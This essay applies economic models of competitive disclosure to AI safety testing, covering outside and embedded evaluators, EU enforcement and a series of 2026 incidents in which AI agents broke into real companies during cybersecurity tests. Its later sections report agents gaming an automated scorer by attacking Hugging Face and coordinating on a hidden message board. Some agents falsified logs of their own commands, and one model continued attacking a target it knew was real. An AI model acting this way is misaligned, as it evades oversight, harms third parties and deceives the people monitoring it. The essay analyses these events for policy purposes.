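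A third obstacle is the pressure to publish quickly. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two news outlets that can each publish a fast report from public information or a slower one with their own reporting. The length of the delay reveals how good a slow outlet's reporters are. Only one outlet in four has good reporters, so a slow outlet usually looks worse than a fast rival whose quality nobody knows. If the outlets acted together, both would be thorough as long as either cared at all about accuracy. When they compete, an outlet that cares only a little about accuracy publishes fast. An embargo that holds both reports until the same day removes the penalty for delay. Developers whose safety tests visibly postpone a release probably face a similar penalty, and a common publication date for test reports might reduce it.

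### When competition works without the condition

The drug companies' silence depends partly on how blunt their tests are. Suppose company 1 could run a test that identifies only 5% of customers as people its drug won't help. For everyone else, the chance that it works rises from 0.2 to just over 0.21. Those customers now prefer drug 1 to its untested rival, which raises company 1's share from 0.25 to 0.475, so silence is no longer an equilibrium.

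Au and Kawai's model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* allows such tests. A version of the drug game with only eager customers shows why disclosure in their model rises with the number of senders. With two companies, the equilibrium spreads customers' beliefs about each drug evenly between 0 and 0.4. A company's chance of a sale then rises in proportion to the belief it creates and stops rising at 0.4, so no other test would win it more customers. The highest belief is 0.6 with three companies and 1 with five, because looking slightly better than average is worth little against four rivals.

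This setting isn't Blackwell-connected, because no company can reveal anything about another's drug. Competition still increases disclosure, since each company gains only by coming first. But full disclosure requires very many companies, and only a handful build the most advanced AI models. A ranking may also be of little use to a regulator. With two companies, no customer comes to believe that either drug is more likely than not to work, so a cautious buyer would still reject both.

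Real developers also differ in reputation, and their models have dangers in common. *Competitive Information Design with Asymmetric Senders*, by Du, Tang and colleagues (2024), shows that there may be no equilibrium when senders start out unequal. Au and Kawai, in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information*, find that correlated quality lowers the reward for disclosing, because a good result for one sender makes a good result for its rival more likely. But if the senders start out unequal and the correlation is close to its maximum, competition becomes so intense that both disclose everything. This is mildly encouraging for cases where two models share most of their methods and one has the better reputation.

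A receiver who can commit in advance to a rule for acting on the evidence has another remedy. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) study senders who each know only about themselves. They prove that the receiver can always choose a rule that makes full honesty an equilibrium and gives the receiver its highest possible payoff. The idea also works when there is only one developer. In the earlier example, the regulator believes that 70 systems in 100 are dangerous, and the developer's slanted test persuades it to allow 60. If the regulator commits to allowing only systems that are certainly safe, the developer's best choice is a perfect test, which gets the 30 safe ones through. But the regulator must then refuse a system that is 90% likely to be safe, which it would rather allow. It must also know how good a test the developer could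 have run, and the developer usually knows that best.

### Who can test which system

| Who tests | What they can reach | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version, the training data, the logs | The developer |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever versions and records the developer shares | The developer, by agreement |
| Rival companies | Released models, and all of a model whose weights are public | The developer's terms of service or licence |
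| Government institutes | Some models before release, others once they are public | Mostly the developer, by voluntary agreement |
| European Commission | Models on the EU market, if necessary with source code | EU law |

Outside evaluators have usually had little time. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies what was the longest continuous access they had given an evaluator before a release. The answers included "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks". Its questionnaire also listed publication terms ranging from letting evaluators publish freely after release to having the company review, possibly redact and publish the report itself.

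Some evaluators have had access to more than the model itself. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic using unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this material, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

Outside testers who get access to a model just before release are too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it, and that risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In the summer's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Apollo, which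 looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

Government institutes also mostly depend on the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. An institute with good staff and early access can add a lot, but a developer that expects an unwelcome result can offer less access next time.

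### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, much as the drug companies do in the second version of the game. Each ran its own safety tests with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published findings that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while the reasoning model o3 did as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company published some results favorable to its rival, which we wouldn't expect from the drug game.

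The exchange let each company test a set of the other's released models, but either could have refused, and neither could examine the other's training records or unreleased systems. Rivals can lose ordinary customer access even more easily. Also in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow benchmarking and safety tests. A company that can decide which uses of its model count as safety testing keeps some control over what its rivals find.

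Anyone with enough computing power can download a model with public weights and run any test on it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing the company's help. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department clearly gains from that conclusion, but anyone, including DeepSeek, can repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models.

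For a finished model with public weights, the setting is therefore close to Blackwell-connected, apart from the cost of testing and the secrecy of the training data. The comparison between American and Chinese models isn't close to it, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their leading models in China or publish the weights, so Chinese laboratories can't examine them as freely as Americans can examine DeepSeek's. This resembles the drug game in which one company can test both products. Buyers can expect to learn more about the open model's faults than the closed model's, whichever is safer.

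### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, as part of Amodei's wider call for industry coordination, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators about the same access as its employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer.

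Giving an evaluator the developer's full access to the model could change the equilibrium completely. A single evaluator with that access would be enough for full revelation, even if every company wanted silence, as long as the evaluator always prefers more information to be revealed and may publish everything.

Anthropic went first, announcing in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This lets outsiders discover more without enabling them to prove more to the public.

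Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Its choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator fits poorly with that aim. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with full access might still reveal no more than its client wants if it has a reason to keep that client happy.

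OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own assignment:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look at whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have it test the monitoring systems.
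- Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

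The access is real but narrower than an employee's. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speaks to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new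 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The publication terms may matter even more, because they let the developer remove evidence from someone else's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions, and may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers can then hold that silence against OpenAI, though not very strongly, since it may have an honest reason, such as security.

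Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise. The programme is a large step towards meeting the condition, because it gives outsiders access to evidence they couldn't see before, but it is still far from Blackwell-connected. No assessor can add whatever information it likes, and because each covers a different area, none can fully check another's findings. If METR missed something in the training run, Transluce would have no right to look for it.

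Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models without relying on developers to volunteer access. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, these powers bring the Commission closer to knowing what the developer knows than any voluntary arrangement does.

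However, the Commission can evaluate a model only to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether the developer complies when the documents it has obtained don't settle that. The rules cover models on the EU market, so the Commission has a weaker claim to see a system that a company uses only internally. It also has to protect trade secrets, so a customer or another government may learn little from its findings.

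### What evidence costs

Access to a model is of little use to outside testers who can't afford to run the tests. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which is a large sum for a nonprofit. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that when tests cost money, even senders who all want more information may produce too little, because each would like the others to pay.

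Opposed interests can help with this problem. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole consider a decision-maker who can't see how hard its investigators work and can reward them only according to the final decision. Suppose a neutral investigator gets a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a change from the status quo. Once she has found a reason to restrict a system, she has an incentive to stop looking, because evidence on the other side might lose her the bonus. If she instead got the bonus when the status quo stayed in place, she could earn it by finding nothing. Using two advocates avoids these problems, because one gains if the regulator restricts the system and the other gains if it doesn't, so each searches hard for evidence on its own side. The decision-maker gets more information this way, or pays less for it.

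In AI, the advocates' rewards come mostly from markets and donors, and these rewards are very unequal. A developer can spend far more on evidence of safety than a charity can spend on evidence of danger. The case for advocates is weaker if only one side can afford to search for evidence.

A rival can also weaken the incentive to search. The explanation begins with a theorem in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019). If two people have different priors but agree on how reliable a test is, each expects a more informative test to move the other, on average, closer to their own prior. For example, if a safety group puts the probability of danger at 0.6 and a regulator puts it at 0.3, the group expects a more informative test to raise the regulator's estimate on average.

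| Accuracy of the test | Where the group expects the regulator to end up, on average | Where the regulator expects the group to end up, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The group thinks danger is likely, so it expects more alarms than the regulator does, and it expects those alarms to change the regulator's mind. The regulator expects fewer alarms, and expects the reassuring results to change the group's mind. Neither is reasoning badly, so warners and reassurers can both sincerely call for more testing, each confident that the results will prove them right. The theorem doesn't apply if they disagree about what a test result means, as people who argue about AI often do.

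In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (2017), Kartik, Lee and Suen apply the same reasoning to experts who pay to search for evidence and can hide what they find. Suppose the regulator initially puts the probability of danger at 0.5, and a safety group benefits in proportion to the regulator's estimate. A search costs the group as much as it would gain from a 0.07 rise in that estimate, and finds evidence half the time. The evidence is equally likely to put the probability at 0.8 or at 0.2, and the group publishes it only if it is alarming. Knowing this, the regulator lowers its estimate to 0.4 when it hears nothing. One search in four finds alarming evidence, which raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, so a search is worth 0.10 on average. This exceeds the cost of 0.07, so the group searches.

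Now suppose there is also a developer with the opposite interest, and everyone knows it has run an independent test of the same accuracy. The developer can't hide an alarming result, because the regulator would infer it from the developer's silence. When the group would have found alarming evidence, the developer's test alone would on average have raised the regulator's belief from 0.4 to about 0.54. A search is now worth only about 0.065 to the group, less than it costs, so the group stops searching.

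This regulator still benefits, because it learns more from the developer's test than it did from the group's occasional findings. But Kartik and colleagues show that the loss of effort can outweigh what the second expert adds, so a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. The group searches less because it expects its opponent's evidence to correct the regulator's mistake. This looks like the free-riding that occurs between two safety groups, but the term is misleading here because the developer isn't working for the group's cause. The result depends on the group's gain being proportional to the regulator's belief. A group that cares only about getting a restriction, and must push the regulator's belief past a threshold to get it, might search harder when an opponent appears.

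Forcing experts to publish everything may not solve the problem. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that a sender who wants to move beliefs in one direction has no reason to look for evidence if it must reveal all its findings, because it can't expect them to move beliefs that way on average. More freedom to conceal can therefore lead to more information.

Whether rivals encourage each other to publish also depends on the costs of publishing and of staying silent. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) varies these costs while taking the evidence as given. An AI company that publishes may have to pay lawyers to redact documents, or may give secrets away to competitors. If publishing is costlier than silence, each sender publishes less when others provide more evidence, because the others will probably correct any unfair suspicion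 without its help. Adding a sender can then leave the receiver worse off, even if the new sender's interests oppose those of the existing one.

The effect reverses if hiding a result costs more than publishing it. A developer that hides a bad result leaves the regulator with too favourable an impression, but it expects other people's evidence to make that impression less favourable. It therefore gains less from hiding the result than it would if it were the only source of evidence, and it may still be penalised later. American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. Where penalties like this outweigh the cost of publishing, each additional source helps the regulator both by providing its own evidence and by giving the others less reason to hide theirs.

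## Does one disclosure of a safety failure force others?

A developer may publish bad news to avoid a fine like Honda's, or because customers and regulators would assume something worse if it kept quiet. Economists call the second process *unravelling*, and it can begin with a single developer that has good news.

### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) worked out the argument for verifiable messages, which a sender can withhold but not fake. Suppose each developer has audited its model and has a safety score equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Customers pay more the higher they expect the score to be. If every developer kept quiet, customers would expect 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would do better to publish it. Customers would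 then expect only 25 from a silent developer, which would give everyone above 25 a reason to publish, and so on down the scale. In equilibrium, customers treat silence as a score of 0, and every developer with a higher score publishes.

For one disclosure to force others, customers have to know that a silent developer has a score and would publish a good one. They also have to infer from its silence that the score is low. If they keep assuming that silent developers score 50, the half that score below 50 can hide their scores.

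Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that competition between senders can make up for a receiver who isn't suspicious enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the information is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known. If a developer and a safety group both hold the log of an incident, the group will publish it if the incident was serious and the developer will publish it if it was trivial, so the regulator can take what it sees at face value. But both sides need the log, and outsiders seldom have a developer's records. An incident on somebody else's computers is an exception, because the victim has its own records.

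### When nobody knows whether there is anything to hide

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that bad news can stay hidden even from a suspicious audience if the audience doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence. Suppose customers think there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the audit. A silent developer may then have a terrible score or no score, so customers can't assume the worst. In equilibrium, developers publish scores above about 41 and hide lower ones, and customers value every silent developer at about 41. Developers who never ran the audit lose out, because customers would value them at 50 if nobody hid a score.

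The cutoff falls as customers become surer that a score exists. If they put the chance at 90%, only scores below 24 stay hidden, and at 99%, only scores below 9. A rival's disclosure can make customers surer. When one developer admits that its agents attacked another company during a routine test, the public learns that such tests can go wrong and leave records, and that other developers who run them may have similar ones. However, the worst results come out last, so the pressure to disclose is weakest for the results a regulator most needs to see.

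In Dye's model, chance determines whether the sender has evidence, but a real developer can choose whether to read its old logs. If it can read them in secret, it loses little by looking, because it can still hide what it finds. If outsiders would notice the search, they would treat later silence as evidence that it found a failure, so it may prefer not to look.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, studied two opposed parties who each have their own chance of finding evidence and hide whatever hurts their case. An arbitrator still learns more from the two of them than from one neutral investigation, partly because when neither presents evidence, the arbitrator can count that against the party who was more likely to have some. A regulator who hears nothing from either a developer or a safety group should therefore lean towards believing the system is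 dangerous, because the developer has the logs and would have published reassuring ones.

Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a model by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) in which the receiver may do better with two senders who want the same extreme outcome than with two who have opposed interests. Suppose two senders each have an independent 50% chance of having seen the safety score, and the regulator wants to estimate it as closely as possible. If the senders are a developer and a safety group, every score has a 50% chance of being disclosed, and the regulator assumes 50 if it hears nothing. If a reseller who also wants the model to look safe replaces the safety group, the regulator is more suspicious when it hears nothing. The developer and the reseller therefore hide only scores below 33, and any score above that has a 75% chance of being disclosed. The regulator's average squared error is about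 11% smaller than with the developer and the safety group.

### Waiting for the other side to speak

The theorems on rival senders assume that everyone chooses at once, but disclosures of real incidents come days or months apart. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that senders who speak in turn may all stay quiet. Each would like to reveal something but knows that others would respond by revealing more, leaving it worse off than if it had stayed silent.

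Giving the regulator a third option is enough to produce this effect. Suppose again that 30 systems in 100 are dangerous. The regulator allows a system if the posterior probability that it is dangerous is below 0.5, requires safeguards if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and bans the system otherwise. The safety group wants safeguards but considers a ban worse than doing nothing, perhaps because development would move to a country with laxer rules. The developer cares only about how many systems the regulator allows without conditions.

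If only the group can test, it uses its test with a false-alarm rate of 3/7, and the regulator requires safeguards for 60 systems. If the developer can respond after seeing the results, it retests those 60 systems with a test that catches about one dangerous system in 25. The regulator bans the system or so that this test catches. Its posterior probability of danger for each of the others falls to 0.49, so it allows them without safeguards. The group gets a ban it didn't want and no safeguards, and a more accurate test would only lead to more bans, so it does better to stay quiet. The developer then has no reason to test anything, and the regulator allows all 100 systems, 30 of them dangerous. Adding a sender has removed information, as in the examples that Li and Norman constructed for senders who move in turn.

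If the developer had to go first, it would reveal everything, because the group would exploit any remaining doubt. The developer would lose 30 systems with a decisive test and 60 by staying silent. If both had to choose their tests at the same time, full revelation would again be the only equilibrium. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) proves more generally that adding a sender who moves first never makes the outcome less informative, and that the outcome is never more informative when senders move in turn than when they move simultaneously. With two possible states, such as safe and dangerous, an extra first mover leads to a more informative equilibrium.

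The order of disclosure doesn't matter when the group wants every system restricted and the developer wants none restricted. In that case, whoever goes first runs a decisive test. The risk of mutual silence arises when senders have mixed aims, as developers and many safety groups do. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) also finds that simultaneous disclosure permits full revelation where sequential disclosure generally doesn't.

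### The hacking disclosures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, one developer after another admitted that its AI agents had broken into real companies during cybersecurity tests. The sequence began with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

| Developer | Break-in | When the developer knew | When it spoke publicly | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier signs of trouble from May | 21 July | The victim, on 16 July |
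| Anthropic | Three organisations, the earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | One unnamed company | Unclear | 5 August | The press or Meta (accounts differ) |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Unclear | September | The press, with Google confirming |

Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that carried out thousands of actions. The company wrote that it didn't know which model was behind the system, and suggested it could be a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model with public weights. Without OpenAI's admission, readers would have gone on looking for a human attacker.

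OpenAI also didn't know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network. It traced that activity to an outside storage account the agents had been using, and on 20 July it found access credentials for Hugging Face among the account's files. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

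OpenAI published the next day. By then the victim had the clue it needed to identify the attacker and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI might have published anyway, but it could hardly have kept the secret for long. This is close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts describe, in which someone who wants the truth known also has the evidence.

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest case of one admission leading to another. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its old tests, starting two days later, on 23 July. It went through 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, which made up three incidents, had led to break-ins at real organisations. The two victims it had been able to reach hadn't noticed anything, so the incidents might never have come to light without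 the review.

Meta's statement gave far less detail. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called it very brief and vague. Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with reporting the story first, on Thursday 6 August, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to the day before.

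Google's case took longest to emerge. Willison (2026) quotes a press report that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies. The break-ins happened in May, before the Hugging Face attack, and Google's confirmation came about two months after OpenAI's.

### Competition or other pressures?

Dye's model explains Google's silence until September better than Grossman's and Milgrom's models do, even though the table resembles unravelling. If the audience had treated silence as guilt, Google would have come under heavy pressure in August, after Anthropic's disclosure and its call for other developers to check their own logs. But outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had found nothing, hadn't looked or was hiding something. If other developers had announced clean reviews, Google's silence would have been more suspicious. Admissions from three rivals suggested that break-ins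 were common, but were not direct evidence about Google.

A shared contractor may explain much of the sequence. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents. At Anthropic and Meta, the models got onto the internet because the tests were set up incorrectly. Once Anthropic had traced its incidents to Irregular's test environment, Irregular's other clients had a specific reason to check their own tests. Irregular also knew about the problem. One set of mistakes may have come to light client by client, which could have happened even without competition between the developers.

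The same doubt applies to Anthropic's decision to search. Anthropic may have feared that silence would look bad after OpenAI's admission, or it may have learned from the admission what to look for. A developer with no competitors could have learned the same lesson from an accident elsewhere. By the time Anthropic published, it had also told Irregular and at least two victims, any of whom might have talked. So OpenAI's disclosure very probably caused the search, but the decision to publish had several possible causes.

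Legal duty explains these disclosures less well. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published well within that time. But those reports are confidential, so the public learns very little from them, and the law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm. Hugging Face had a different kind of obligation because it had customers' data to protect, and it promised to contact anyone affected as required.

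Competition did influence how Anthropic presented the news. Anthropic praised OpenAI, which Nolan (2026) calls its bitter rival, for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said that it had found them through its own review and that its models had used an open internet connection instead of breaking out. It also considered the cause closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of OpenAI's models as misaligned.

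Anthropic's early admission let it draw this comparison before anyone else did. But it also published facts that give readers reason to reject its interpretation. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and didn't stop. Another, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

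### Two reports on the same attack

Two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published one of 37 pages. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, jointly published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had invited the investigators in and decided what they could examine.

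The joint report changed the public account of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. Some of their tasks were impossible to solve legitimately, and they expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

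Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command, though only in small trials. That is alarming for anyone who relies on such records to monitor AI systems. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint findings, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

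OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led its staff to agents who were using an internal software store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to the store. It took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed warnings.

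OpenAI's July statement had said only that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the activity on its own network, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. Unravelling is a good explanation for the fuller account in August. Once OpenAI had admitted responsibility, everyone knew it had weeks of logs, so silence about those weeks would have looked bad. An audience can press for details of an incident it knows about, but it has much less power to force disclosure of one it has never heard of.

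Even under this pressure, OpenAI didn't disclose everything. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. It also included no code, whereas Hugging Face's July report had contained specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI set the limits of the joint investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and focused mostly on the last week, so it excluded the first signs in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own network. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response and its planned repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could state whether a cut mattered to their conclusions, and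 they reported that they had disclosed any important cuts. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they raised questions about gaps in the first sets.

The timing also favoured OpenAI. The two reports came out on the same day, but OpenAI had given feedback on the joint report before publication and could write its own with that report in mind. It also drew on the investigation. METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check its claims.

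The investigators took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. Their need for future invitations may be a bigger problem. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders affected some decisions about drafting and cuts. The investigators stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar cases.

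### Analysts and rating agencies

Two studies of financial markets, both about senders who reassure rather than warn, show how much depends on who chooses the sender. Share analysts tend to be too optimistic about the companies they follow, partly because their employers want those companies' business. Rating agencies are paid by the companies whose debt they rate.

*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) studied 15 mergers of American brokerage houses. When both houses had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm often dismissed one of them. This reduced competition among the company's analysts for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Compared with similar companies, the affected ones lost about one analyst, and their average earnings forecast became more optimistic by roughly 0.15% of the share price. The effect was much stronger for companies that few analysts had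 followed, where losing one removed a larger share of the competition.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found the opposite when Fitch grew into a serious rival to the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Across industries and years from the mid-1990s to 2006, the two older agencies gave better ratings where Fitch had a larger share of the market. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Fitch's share raised the average rating by between a tenth and a half of a notch (one notch is the step from A− to A). The ratings also became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. Fitch's growth was further from random than the mergers were, so other changes in those industries may explain part of the result.

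How each business works helps explain the difference. A company can't stop an unfriendly analyst from publishing a forecast, and investors can compare it with other forecasts and, within months, with actual earnings. But a company that wants a better credit rating can take its business to another agency. When there are more agencies, the company has more choice, and each agency has less future profit to lose by damaging its reputation. Defaults are also rare and may come years after the rating, so investors are slow to discover that an agency has been too generous.

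Outside evaluators of AI risk becoming like rating agencies. Developers decide which evaluators to let in and what they can examine, and serious failures may take a long time to appear. If several evaluators compete for the next invitation, the developer can favour the most accommodating one even if it pays none of them. A regulator could make the arrangement more like the market for analysts by choosing a second evaluator, giving it the same transcripts, and letting it publish on its own terms.

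## Does competition restrain exaggerated warnings?

Share analysts and rating agencies tend to be too optimistic, and earnings or defaults eventually reveal their errors. Only some warnings about AI can be checked in a similar way. If a developer warns that its model can break into computer networks, anyone with access to the model can try it on one, but no rival can test a researcher's warning that future systems may kill everyone. Both kinds of warning caused public disputes in 2026.

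### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to Anthropic's *Securing critical software for the AI era*, the company had used the model for a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, which lets partners use the model to repair important software.

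Outsiders could check very little of this at first. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Describing those flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic gave technical details only for some that the software's makers had already fixed. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it left readers with a small sample chosen by Anthropic.

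The size of the leap also depended on which of Anthropic's tests one read about. In attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had managed 2 in several hundred attempts. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that on CyberGym, a benchmark of attacks on real software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The Firefox comparison makes a much better headline, though both may be accurate.

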